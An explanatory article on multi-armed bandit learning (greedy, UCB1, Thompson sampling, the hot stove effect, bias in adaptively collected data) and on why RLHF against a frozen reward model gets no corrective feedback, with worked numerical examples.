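# When a learner that chooses its own tests corrects itself: bandit feedback and frozen learned proxies

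## Options, estimates and where the score comes from

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner (a person, or more often an algorithm) repeatedly picks from a set of options and receives a payoff that depends partly on luck, trying to collect as much as it can over many rounds. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of them has to decide which machine to play next without knowing which pays best. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the study of the problem to Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while still finding out which treatment works. Website owners now face the same problem when they decide which advert to show the next visitor.

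Training a language model can look much the same. The model writes a response, something scores it, and the training procedure makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Whether this process corrects its own mistakes depends heavily on what scores the responses. Ground truth here means the value the designers care about, or a measurement of it that is right on average. If ground truth scores each pick, picking an overrated option produces evidence that it is overrated. If the scores come from a model fitted once to old data, the pick produces no new evidence, and the learner can keep exploiting the same mistake.

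### Rewards, estimates and regret

In the standard version of the problem, each option $a$ has a fixed mean reward $r(a)$ between 0 and 1, which the learner does not know. In round $t$ the learner chooses an option $a_t$ and sees a noisy reward with mean $r(a_t)$. It sees no reward for the options it did not choose, a restriction researchers call bandit feedback. For example, a doctor who gives a patient one of two drugs does not learn how that patient would have done on the other.

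The learner usually estimates an option's value by averaging the rewards it has seen from that option. Averages over a few trials are unreliable, and the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so an estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many trials. A policy is the rule or model that maps a situation to a choice. In the plain bandit problem the situation is the same every round, but in a contextual bandit it varies (a different patient, a different visitor to the website), and the policy can take the difference into account.

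In this example, a learner has 10,000 rounds to choose among three options. Each reward is a yes or a no, so an option's mean reward is its rate of yeses.

| Option | True rate | Estimate before the first round | Trials behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1,000 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |

The learner has the estimates and the numbers of trials, but not the true rates, so the best option, C, looks worst, and the worst option, B, looks best. Errors this large are rare for any one option. An option with a true rate of 0.5 gives nine or more yeses in ten trials only about 1% of the time, and an option with a true rate of 0.8 gives four or fewer about 0.6% of the time. But when there are many options, some are likely to have errors this large. Among a thousand options that all have B's true rate, about eleven will show nine or more yeses after ten trials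 each, and a learner that picks the highest estimate will almost certainly pick one of those.

The usual measure of how badly a learner does is cumulative regret: the total value lost over all rounds compared with always choosing the best option. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write it for $T$ rounds as

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T r^{*} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t) = \sum_{a} \Delta(a)\, N_T(a).$$

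Here $r^{*}$ is the mean reward of the best option, $\Delta(a) = r^{*} - r(a)$ is the gap between the best option and option $a$, and $N_T(a)$ is the number of times the learner chose $a$. In the example $r^{*}$ is 0.8, so each choice of A adds 0.2 to the regret, each choice of B adds 0.3, and each choice of C adds nothing. A learner that chose A 4,000 times, B 1,000 times and C 5,000 times would have a regret of 800 + 300 = 1,100. It would have collected 6,900 yeses on average, compared with 8,000 if it had always chosen C.

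The formula uses mean rewards rather than the yeses and noes that the learner happened to get, so a lucky streak on a bad option does not count as good play. It also uses the true means, so a learner cannot calculate its regret from its own scores. If those scores are wrong, the learner can have an excellent record according to them and still have a large regret.

### A stand-in for the judge

For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the option is a response. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) sets the problem up this way, as a contextual bandit with a ground-truth reward for every pair of prompt and response. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) instead treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate choice, which suits the design of training algorithms. The choice between these setups makes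 little difference to the question of where the score comes from.

Ideally, a person would judge every response the model gives in training. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes this as the natural form of the problem and cites cost as the reason hardly anyone does it. Developers therefore use a proxy, which scores options in place of ground truth.

The best-known proxy is the reward model, a learned model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number. The best-known procedure that uses one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Hired labelers wrote sample answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labelers then ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt. The researchers fitted a reward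 model $r_\theta$ to these rankings, modeling the probability that a labeler prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ as $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Finally, they used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) to train the policy to maximize its score minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model it started from.

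The reward model was trained on labelers' rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. The PPO stage then ran for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts, and its data contained no human labels. In each episode the current policy wrote a new response to a prompt, the reward model returned a number, and the episode ended. OpenAI's researchers call this a "bandit environment", and formally it is one, because the policy gets a reward only for the response it chose. But that reward is the output of a model fitted beforehand. The same 6-billion-parameter reward model scored policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters.

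The PPO stage samples on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the current policy, but it receives no fresh labels, meaning new ground-truth judgements of those responses. Its quarter of a million new responses therefore added no information about human preferences. The researchers note that one can alternate the stages, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy and fitting a new reward model. Some of their comparisons did come from policies already trained with PPO, but most came from the earlier supervised policies.

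A reward model resembles the column of estimates in the three-option example, except that every estimate in the example is based on at least ten trials. Labelers have seen almost none of the responses that a policy might write, so the reward model extrapolates scores for the rest from the responses they did see, and a score doesn't indicate whether it was extrapolated. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that, with limited feedback, the model can assign inaccurate rewards to inputs outside its training data.

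### Two questions in the word "online"

The word "online" does not reliably indicate that training gets fresh labels, because papers use it differently. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) applies "online" to PPO against a reward model fitted to a fixed set of preferences, because PPO trains on samples from the current policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) calls the same arrangement offline, because the preference data are fixed. Xiong and colleagues also write of "offline PPO". *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) uses both words for one procedure, in which developers train reward models offline and then use them to supply the reward in the online phase.

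Some definitions of "online" are stricter. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls an algorithm online only if it can keep querying the preference oracle during training. The oracle is whatever reveals the true preference between two responses. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, accept feedback from either the oracle or its "approximator", as long as it arrives during training. Their definition therefore treats a frozen reward model the same as a panel of human judges.

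These usages are all correct, but they concern two separate questions. The first is whether the current policy chose the scored option or somebody else chose it earlier. The second is whether the score is ground truth or a proxy's estimate. Any combination of answers is possible.

| | The score is ground truth | The score is a proxy's guess |
|---|---|---|
| **The current policy chose the option** | A bandit algorithm picks an advert, and the visitor clicks on it or does not | InstructGPT's PPO stage: the policy writes a response, and the reward model scores it |
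| **Somebody else chose the option earlier** | HH-RLHF: a stored set of about 170,000 chats in which a person marked the better of two replies | Open-Hermes-Preferences: a stored set of about a million preferences, for which a ranking model ordered the responses |

Gao and colleagues include both stored data sets in their survey, and they also separate the source of the data from the source of the feedback. The advert belongs under ground truth only if clicks are what the website's owner wants. An owner who wants satisfied customers, and counts clicks because they are easy to count, is using a proxy. Human judgements need a similar qualification. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and while that noise averages out over many judgements, a bias that all the labelers share does not.

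Language models can also get ground truth on their own choices. The loop in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) draws a prompt, samples two answers from the current policy, and asks the preference oracle which is better. It then adds the result to a growing data set, refits the reward model to all of it, and optimizes the policy against the new reward model. This reward model isn't a frozen learned proxy, which is a scoring model that developers fit once and then optimize against without any new ground truth. However, the paper allows the oracle to be "a human labeler or a scoring model", and if it is a scoring model, the loop can keep querying it indefinitely without further human input.

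Who picks the options matters even when no new labels arrive. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two training methods that used the same preference data and loss function. One took its pairs of responses from a fixed data set. The other sampled pairs from the current policy and ranked them with a preference model fitted to that same data set. The researchers evaluated both methods with a separate "golden" preference model, which they treated as ground truth. Across four data sets, the second method generally did better at the same KL divergence, a measure of how far an optimized policy has moved from its starting policy. They thought this needed explaining because in ordinary reinforcement learning the online learner wins by getting ground-truth rewards, and here it got none. The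 improvement therefore doesn't show that fresh labels were coming in.

Another option is to keep the policy and change the judge. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes two such reference runs, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write experiment plans for alignment research. In one, the scores come from Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model that plays the expert. In the other, they come from Haiku 4.5 itself, using the expert's grading prompt. The researchers treat training on the expert's scores as the best case and call it impractical for language model training. Opus 4.5 is ground truth only because the experiment defines it that way, but the trade-off is realistic, since better judges cost more and so can score fewer responses.

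### What will each learner do?

Suppose now that several learners start from the same estimates for A, B and C, and each has 10,000 rounds.

One learner always picks the option with the highest estimate, sees a real yes or no, and updates that option's average. A second picks by the same rule, but its reward is the stored estimate of the option it picked, so choosing B returns 0.9 whatever B would really have yielded. A third gets real yeses and noes but picks the option whose confidence interval (the range of true rates that the trials so far leave plausible) has the highest upper end. Researchers call this optimism. A fourth gets no new rewards and picks the option whose interval has the highest lower end, which researchers call pessimism.

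All four learners have a record that B has been tried only ten times, but only the optimist and the pessimist use this count. How many rounds does each learner spend on B? Does any of them return to C, which is the best of the three options but has the lowest estimate? And if a learner leaves B, settles on A and so loses 0.2 a round, would the rewards it sees show that it had settled too early?

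## How fresh feedback corrects options the learner overrates

The learner that always picks the highest estimate and gets real rewards starts with B, because B's record shows nine yeses in ten trials. B's true rate is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, replace the random rewards by their average, so that each new trial of B adds half a yes. After $n$ further trials, B's estimate is

$$\frac{9 + 0.5n}{10 + n}.$$

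The learner drops B once B's estimate falls below A's estimate of 0.6. The two estimates are equal at $n = 30$, so dropping B takes 31 trials, which add 31 × 0.3 = 9.3 units of regret.

The number 31 comes from B's early luck. At A's rate, ten trials would have produced six yeses, so B's record starts with three yeses too many. Each further trial of B reduces that surplus by 0.1, and the learner stops picking B when the surplus runs out. If B's true rate were 0.59, the surplus would last for 300 trials, but each would lose only 0.01 yeses compared with picking A. In both cases, the learner gets about three fewer yeses than it would have by picking A.

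With real yeses and noes, the number of trials before the learner drops B varies a lot. Six noes in a row would be enough. Over many runs the average is between 32 and 36 trials, and a few runs in a hundred last more than 100 trials.

If the reward had been B's stored estimate, that estimate would have stayed at 0.9 for all 10,000 rounds.

Real rewards correct this learner's estimate of B, but once it drops B, it settles on A, and nothing prompts it to try C again. An optimistic learner also corrects its estimate of B, but it has a reason to go back to C.

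### The optimist's rule

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe optimism as a general recipe. The learner works out which versions of the world are plausible given its data, picks the most favorable one, and acts as if it were true. In a bandit problem, the most favorable plausible rate for an option is the upper end of its confidence interval.

The standard algorithm of this kind is UCB1 (UCB stands for upper confidence bound), which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyzed. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule in two steps. First try every option once. Then, in each round, choose the option with the largest index

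$$\hat r(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average reward from option $a$ so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the learner has chosen it, and $t$ is the number of rounds so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, equal to half the width of the confidence interval. It shrinks when the learner tries the option and grows very slowly when it doesn't.

Suppose that UCB1 starts from the stored estimates in the example and counts the 1,020 stored trials as rounds. The bonus is then about 1.18 for B and C, which have ten trials each, and 0.12 for A, which has a thousand. The indices are 2.08 for B, 1.58 for C and 0.72 for A. These intervals are much too wide at first, since no rate can exceed 1, but only the ranking affects the choice. UCB1 therefore starts with B, as the greedy learner did. After nine trials at B's average rate, B's index has fallen below C's,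 and UCB1 tries C. A, the greedy learner's fallback, comes last because its thousand trials leave little uncertainty about its rate.

### Why an inferior option soon runs out of chances

The regret bound for UCB1 rests on a short argument. Assume for the moment that every interval holds, meaning that each option's true rate lies inside its interval, and suppose that the learner chooses an inferior option $a$. The best option's index is at least $r^*$, its true rate. Since the learner chose $a$, the index of $a$ must be at least as high. But the average for $a$ can be at most one bonus above its true rate, and the index adds one more bonus, so the index of $a$ is at most two bonuses above its true rate. Two bonuses must therefore cover the whole gap between $a$ and the best option:

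$$2\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}} \ge \Delta(a), \qquad \text{which means} \qquad n_a \le \frac{8 \ln t}{\Delta(a)^2}.$$

The learner chooses an inferior option only while the option's interval is at least as wide as its gap. Every choice narrows the interval, so the learner stops choosing the option after about $8 \ln T / \Delta(a)^2$ choices in $T$ rounds.

Intervals do sometimes fail, and the rest of the proof limits how much damage this does. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality (the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound) puts the chance that an average misses its true rate by a full bonus in a given direction at no more than $1/t^4$. Nobody knows in advance how often the learner will have tried each option by round $t$, so the proof adds up the chances of failure over all possible pairs of counts for the best option and the inferior one. There are fewer than $t^2$ pairs, and each contributes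 at most $2/t^4$, which makes at most $2/t^2$ for the round. Added up over all rounds, however many there are, this comes to at most $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3 extra choices. One more choice covers rounding, and the average number of times UCB1 chooses an inferior option is at most

$$\frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta(a)^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

The bonus includes a logarithm so that the learner returns to good options that start badly. Without it, the best option could fall behind after a few unlucky trials and never be tried again.

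For a learner that starts without any data and plays 10,000 rounds of the example, the bound works out as follows.

| Option | Gap to the best option | Most choices, on average | Most regret, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1,846 | 369 |
| B | 0.3 | 823 | 247 |
| C | 0 | no limit | 0 |

The total regret is about 616, compared with 2,000 for always choosing A and 3,000 for always choosing B. The learner tries A more often than B because A's average reward is closer to C's, which makes A harder to tell apart from C.

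Since the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, it reaches only about 923 after a million rounds, which is less than a thousandth of a unit per round. It is useless for short runs because it exceeds 0.3 per round until about round 1,650, and no learner in this example could lose more than that.

The bound is also loose. Auer and colleagues give a more complicated algorithm, UCB2, with a bound whose leading term can be almost sixteen times smaller. Another variant, UCB1-Tuned, accounts for how much each option's rewards vary. It clearly beat UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, although they couldn't prove a bound for it.

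A simpler way to keep testing is to pick a random option in a fixed share of rounds and the option with the highest estimate in the rest. If that share is one round in ten, the learner loses about 167 units to random picks alone over 10,000 rounds of the example, well below UCB1's guarantee. But it loses about 16,700 over a million rounds, because it never stops testing options it has good reason to reject. Auer and colleagues show that this method can also achieve logarithmic regret if the share of random picks falls over time. But setting the schedule requires knowing roughly how far the second-best option is behind the best. In their experiments, the method usually did best when they tuned it well, but its performance deteriorated quickly when they didn't.

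All these figures are averages over many runs, and a single run can go much worse. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that UCB algorithms have a small chance of regret proportional to the number of rounds. This chance shrinks only as a power of the number of rounds, and they report that algorithms that don't know in advance how long they will run can hardly improve on this.

### From fixed schedules to upper confidence bounds

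*Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) introduced upper confidence bounds to bandit problems. Robbins had proposed a method for two options in 1952. His learner tested each option at rounds fixed in advance and otherwise picked the one with the higher average. If the tests become rarer over time but never stop, the average reward approaches that of the best option. But someone has to set the schedule before seeing any data, and the ideal schedule depends on the true rates.

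Lai and Robbins's rule uses the results so far to choose each test. The leader is the option with the highest estimate among those that have had a reasonable share of the trials. The other options take turns as challengers. If a challenger's upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's estimate, the learner tests the challenger; otherwise it tests the leader. Under this rule, the number of trials of each inferior option grows only logarithmically. Lai and Robbins proved that, in the long run, no rule that does well on every such problem can test inferior options less often.

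Two years later, Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* gave a class of simpler rules based on upper confidence bounds, which also performed well in simulations of moderate length. In 1995 Agrawal reduced the index to a simple function of an option's total reward, and UCB1 is a variant of his method. Auer and colleagues added a guarantee for any number of rounds, whereas the earlier results held only as the number of rounds approached infinity.

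### Optimism that a test can disprove

It may seem odd that a learner should deal with overrated options by overrating every option on purpose. A decomposition of the regret helps to explain why this works. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use it for more complicated problems, but it applies to a single round of a bandit too. If $U$ is the index of the chosen option, the loss in that round is

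$$r^* - r(a_t) = (r^* - U) + (U - r(a_t)).$$

When the intervals hold, the highest index is at least $r^*$, so the first bracket is zero or negative. The loss is therefore at most the second bracket, which is the amount by which the learner overrated its pick. An optimistic learner can lose a lot in a round only by choosing an option whose index is far above its mean reward. The rewards from that option will tend to be lower than the index, and they bring the index down.

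Ortner (2008), in *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable*, puts the same idea in terms borrowed from Karl Popper, who held that a scientific hypothesis must be open to refutation. An optimistic belief should lead the learner to the test that could disprove it. If the test does not disprove the belief, the learner is doing well anyway. UCB1 meets this requirement because it makes optimistic estimates of each option's reward, and the learner tests an estimate by choosing that option.

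Ortner also shows what happens when the requirement fails, using a world with two states. The learner starts in the first state and has two actions, one of which gives more reward than the other. Neither action ever leads to the second state, but the learner doesn't know this. An optimistic learner assumes that the second state gives the maximum reward forever and that one of the actions has some small chance of leading there. If the learner cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, any chance above zero justifies trying for as long as it takes. So it keeps taking that action, even if it is the one that gives less reward. A thousand failures would make a 1% chance very implausible, but they hardly count against a chance of one in a million, and no number of failures can prove that the chance is zero.

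One remedy is to give less weight to rewards in the distant future, because the learner can then calculate when further attempts stop being worthwhile. The problem also disappears if the learner can get from any state to any other. But Ortner offers no general solution for a learner that must choose between risking never stopping and risking stopping one attempt too early.

Thompson sampling, the method in Thompson's 1933 paper, uses randomness where UCB1 uses a bonus. For yes/no rewards, the learner starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each option, then updates these distributions as results come in. In each round it draws one rate at random from each option's distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw. Draws for options with few trials vary widely, so these options sometimes have the highest draw. C, with four yeses in ten trials, would draw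 a rate above 0.6 about one time in ten, so the learner would soon return to it once B's estimate had come down. Nobody proved a logarithmic regret bound for Thompson sampling until 2012. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that its regret is essentially the same as that of UCB algorithms.

### What self-correction depends on

The proof for UCB1 relies on some explicit assumptions and on others built into the bandit problem. Five of these matter for deciding whether another system will correct itself in the same way.

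1. The observed reward is the true one on average. Auer and colleagues require only that each reward, given everything that happened earlier, has the option's true rate as its mean. The noise can be large, and the rewards of different options can be related. (Their proof also needs rewards within a known range, but Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe versions that cope with occasional extreme values.) But if the rewards always overstated B by 0.4, its average would settle near 0.9, the interval would close around that figure, and the learner would end up preferring B to C with great confidence. To check this condition, compare the scores of the options the learner actually picks with the best available measurement of what the designers want.

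2. The world does not change in response to the learner's choices. UCB1 treats an old reward as being as informative as a new one, which is a mistake if choosing an option alters what it will yield. Auer and colleagues leave it open whether their techniques extend to such cases. Researchers have studied an extreme version in which an opponent sets the rewards. Against such an opponent any learner without randomness, including UCB1, can have a regret of half a unit per round. A randomized algorithm called Exp3 has a guarantee of $\sqrt{2TK \ln K}$ for $K$ options, which comes to about 257 in the example and is lower than UCB1's 616. But as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out, regret becomes hard to interpret if the opponent reacts to the learner, because a learner that had always chosen the same option would have faced different rewards. The thing to check is whether an option's earlier results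 would still be typical if the learner tried it today.

3. The truth lies in the model class, meaning the set of patterns that the learner's model can represent. With a separate average for each of three options this is trivially true, since any three rates will fit. A learner with many options has to use a model that generalizes from one to another. Suppose it assumes that clicks rise or fall in a straight line with the size of an advert, when medium-sized adverts actually do best. More data will then make it surer of the wrong line. Pacchiano and colleagues found that optimism can make errors in a learned model worse, because the learner may fixate on exploiting its least accurate models and collect mostly worthless experience. A useful check is whether the predictions for the options the learner picks become as accurate as the noise in the rewards allows.

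4. Tests are affordable and survivable. The guarantee in the example leaves room for 823 trials of B, which is fine for adverts and unacceptable for a harmful drug. Chen and colleagues name clinical trials and autonomous systems among the areas where collecting data may be very expensive or high-stakes. The regret formula also assumes that a bad trial costs a fixed amount and that the learner then gets another turn. In a second example of Ortner's, the learner starts in a state with two actions, both of which take it to another state for good. It can try one of them and will never find out about the other. The condition holds if, after the worst result a test could have, the learner can still choose from the same options and the designers can still accept the cost.

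5. Updates follow soon. UCB1 recalculates its indices after every reward. Suppose that the greedy learner at the start of this section updated its estimates only once every 1,000 rounds. It would spend the first 1,000 rounds on B and lose 300 units, compared with 9.3 when it updates after each trial. Late rewards have a similar effect, because the learner goes on choosing B while the first results are on their way. What matters is the number of choices the learner makes between a mistake and the update that takes it into account, so a delay of one day is harmless for a system that makes ten choices a day and expensive for one that makes a million.

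## Why options the learner underrates can stay wrong

The greedy learner picks B for 31 rounds and then A for the remaining 9,969. It loses 9.3 units in total on B and 0.2 units per round on A, or about 2,003 units in all. Nearly all of that loss comes from never trying C again, since only another trial could correct its estimate of C.

Eleven more trials of C at its true rate would raise its average above 0.6, and the learner would then stay with C. By the learner's estimates, those trials would lose about 2.2 units, though they would actually lose nothing because C is the best option. But a greedy learner never accepts a small loss now to make better choices later.

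The rewards from A don't reveal the error either, because the learner expects 0.6 from A and gets 0.6. When the learner picks an option it overrates, the rewards fall short of its estimate, but an underrated option that it never picks produces no rewards to compare with the estimate.

C had an unusually bad start in this example, but a learner with less data can go wrong after much less bad luck. Suppose a greedy learner starts with no data and tries each option once. C returns a no 20% of the time, and at least one of A and B returns a yes 80% of the time, so both happen in 16% of runs. C's average is then 0, while the average of any option that has returned a yes stays above 0. The learner therefore never tries C again and loses at least 0.2 in every later round. Averaged over all runs, the loss is at least 32,000 units in a million rounds, compared with UCB1's bound of 923.

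### The hot stove effect

Learners repeat what has worked, so they tend to give up on options that look worse at first than they really are. Mark Twain wrote about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used the name "hot stove effect" for the same pattern in people and organizations.

In the simplest example, an option gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true mean is 0. The learner tries it once, and tries it a second time only if the first reward was +1.

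| Results | Chance | Average |
|---|---|---|
| −1, and no second trial | 1/2 | −1 |
| +1, then +1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| +1, then −1 | 1/4 | 0 |

The expected average is

$$\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac14(1) + \tfrac14(0) = -0.25.$$

Each reward is unbiased, and the learner averages them correctly. The average is still too low because a second trial dilutes a lucky first result, while an unlucky first result is never followed by another trial. If a thousand such learners pooled their roughly 1,500 rewards, the average would be close to 0, but the average of their thousand separate averages would be about −0.25.

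If these learners also have a safe option that always pays 0, half of them abandon the risky option after one trial, although the two are equally good on average. An observer might conclude that they dislike risk. Denrell and March offer this effect of learning as an alternative to the usual explanations of risk aversion and resistance to change, which appeal to character or culture. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* also shows that the effect is weaker in learners that adapt slowly, imprecisely or with an unreliable memory. These learners try more risky and new options, but they also stay longer with options that really are poor.

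A learner can keep underrating an option even if it still samples that option occasionally. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of one university but hires a few from another when it can't fill its positions. In the paper's main illustration, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then draws ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

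The reason is again that later payoffs dilute the early ones. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten further payoffs bring the expected average down to 1/6. If they average −1, one further payoff brings it only to −2/3. Denrell proves that the average is too low in expectation whenever a better first impression leads to a larger second sample, whatever the distribution of payoffs. The bias fades as samples grow, if the learner keeps sampling.

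Low ratings are also common among Bayesian learners, even though they start from a prior (their beliefs before seeing any data) and give less weight to small samples. Denrell shows that the beliefs of such learners are right on average, but that most of the learners end up rating their option below the prior mean if payoffs and prior are both normally distributed. In the same illustration, 53.4% do so when the payoffs vary as much as the options' true means, and 57.7% when the variance of the payoffs is five times as large. These learners have smaller samples, so their beliefs stay close to the prior mean. The average is still right because a minority with larger samples has high beliefs that are further from the prior mean.

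Denrell calls this underestimation because he compares beliefs with the average option. In this setting, a correct Bayesian belief is equally likely to be too high or too low relative to the option that the learner actually faced. The hot stove effect therefore skews the distribution of Bayesian learners' beliefs without biasing them, but it does bias learners that rely on plain averages.

### Too low for each option, too high for the winner

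Bandit algorithms routinely produce data with this bias. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*, proved that after any fixed number of rounds, every option's observed average is, in expectation, at or below its true mean if the learner's rule meets two conditions. The first, which they call Exploit, is that if the learner would choose an option with a given average, it would also choose it with a higher one, other things being equal. The second is that when the learner doesn't choose an option, that option's results don't affect which other option it chooses. With only two options, the first condition is enough.

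Greedy selection, greedy selection with occasional random picks, Thompson sampling, and lil' UCB (a later relative of UCB1) all meet both conditions. The bias is zero only if an option's results don't affect how often the learner chooses it. Nie and colleagues simulated five options with true means between 0.25 and 1, and rewards with a standard deviation of 1. After 40 rounds, the bias was −0.37 for the greedy learner, −0.35 for lil' UCB, and −0.27 for a learner that made one pick in ten at random.

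This is consistent with the earlier point that a learner picking the highest estimate tends to pick an overrated option. In any single run, the option with the highest average has probably been lucky, but the lucky option differs from run to run. Across all runs, any one option's average is too low in expectation.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separated the two effects and called the earlier paper's title misleading for practitioners, because its theorem covers only an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. For such an option they give the bias exactly, even when the results determine when the experiment stops:

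$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat r,\, n)}{\text{E}[n]},$$

where $\hat r$ is the option's average and $n$ is the number of trials. In the +1 or −1 example the covariance is 0.375 and the expected number of trials is 1.5, which gives −0.25 again. The more strongly good results lead to further trials, the larger the downward bias.

Stopping on a good result has the opposite effect. Someone who tries an option with a true rate of 0.5 until the first yes will record an average of about 0.69 in expectation. Choosing which option to report based on the results also raises its recorded average. All three effects are present when an experimenter uses lil' UCB to search for the best option, and Shin and colleagues prove that the average of the option it reports is too high in expectation. Anyone who deploys that option should expect it to do somewhat worse than it did in the experiment.

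Nie and colleagues tested several corrections. The simplest is to draw two rewards at each choice, use the first to guide later choices and keep the second for the estimate. This removes the bias but halves the data behind each estimate, and in their short experiments it raised the mean squared error by 1% to 35%. Weighting each reward by one over the probability of the choice that produced it also removes the bias, but it more than doubled the error.

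Their own method estimates the true means by finding the values that best explain the rewards, given the learner's sequence of choices. In the short experiments, it left 2% to 18% of the bias and reduced the error every time. However, it requires knowing the learner's rule and adding random noise to its choices during the experiment. Both this method and the simple one must be in place before the data are collected, so neither can correct the bias in an existing log.

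### What an optimistic learner never finds out

The UCB1 bonus brings the learner back to C, but it makes the learner test an option only until that option is clearly not the best. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) point out in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that logarithmic regret is possible only if the learner tries inferior options less and less often.

Lai and Robbins's limit shows how little a very good learner finds out about them. For yes/no rewards, the long-run number of trials of an option with true rate $p$ is about

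$$\frac{\ln T}{p \ln\frac{p}{r^*} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r^*}}.$$

For a learner that starts without data and plays 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 41 trials of B and 88 of A. These figures are rough because the limit is exact only for very long runs. The typical error is about 0.08 for B and 0.004 for C. Playing a million rounds instead of 10,000 would add only about 21 trials of B.

Knowing little about B barely reduces this learner's reward, because it will rarely choose B anyway. But that ignorance matters if somebody wants to use the log for another purpose. Suppose the options are drugs and the hospital has to withdraw C because of a side effect. A is better than B by 0.1, but with only 88 trials of A and 41 of B, sampling error alone would make B look better about one time in seven. So although the hospital has 10,000 results, they give it only a weak basis for choosing between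 A and B. Methods that learn from fixed logs have to deal with this problem throughout.

The bias can also last. In Nie and colleagues' simulations, the best option's average soon became accurate under lil' UCB, but the other options' averages could remain too low after many rounds. Under the greedy rule, even the best option's average stayed too low, because in some runs the learner had stopped choosing it after poor early results.

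### When varied situations do the exploring

Greedy learners sometimes do very well without deliberate testing. Bastani and colleagues studied contextual bandits in which the learner sees a list of numbers $X$ describing each new patient or customer. Each option has its own linear formula that predicts the reward from $X$. The greedy learner fits these formulas to past results and picks the option with the highest prediction.

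Suppose there are two drugs and the only feature is the patient's age, measured as a difference from the average. Suppose also that the formulas have no constant term, so neither drug has a general advantage. If the learner underrates a drug for older patients, it must overrate that drug for younger ones. It will therefore tend to give the drug to younger patients, and their results will correct the formula for older patients too.

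The general condition, which Bastani and colleagues call covariate diversity, is that for some positive number $\lambda_0$ and every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\text{E}\left[XX^\top \mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0.$$

Let $u$ be the difference between the two fitted formulas, so that the first drug looks at least as good for patients with $X^\top u \ge 0$. The condition requires this group to vary in every direction, however wrong the formulas are. Each drug therefore always goes to some minimum share of patients, who differ enough for the learner to fit that drug's formula accurately. With two options and some standard assumptions, the greedy learner's regret then grows only logarithmically.

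The guarantee fails if the formulas include a constant term, because the learner can then underrate an option for everyone. The three-option example is an extreme case, since the formulas for A, B and C contain only a constant. The guarantee can also fail with more than two options, because for each patient, some other option may look better than the underrated one.

Later work extends and explains the positive result. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) reports that with enough diversity the greedy algorithm almost matches the best possible regret rate, averaged over a prior. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for when a greedy learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Roughly, what the learner observes from a wrong choice must be enough to show that it is wrong. Seeing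 A yield 0.6 isn't enough unless the learner already knows that one of the options yields 0.8. When the condition holds, almost any algorithm succeeds, so the greedy learner's success is due more to the problem than to the greedy rule.

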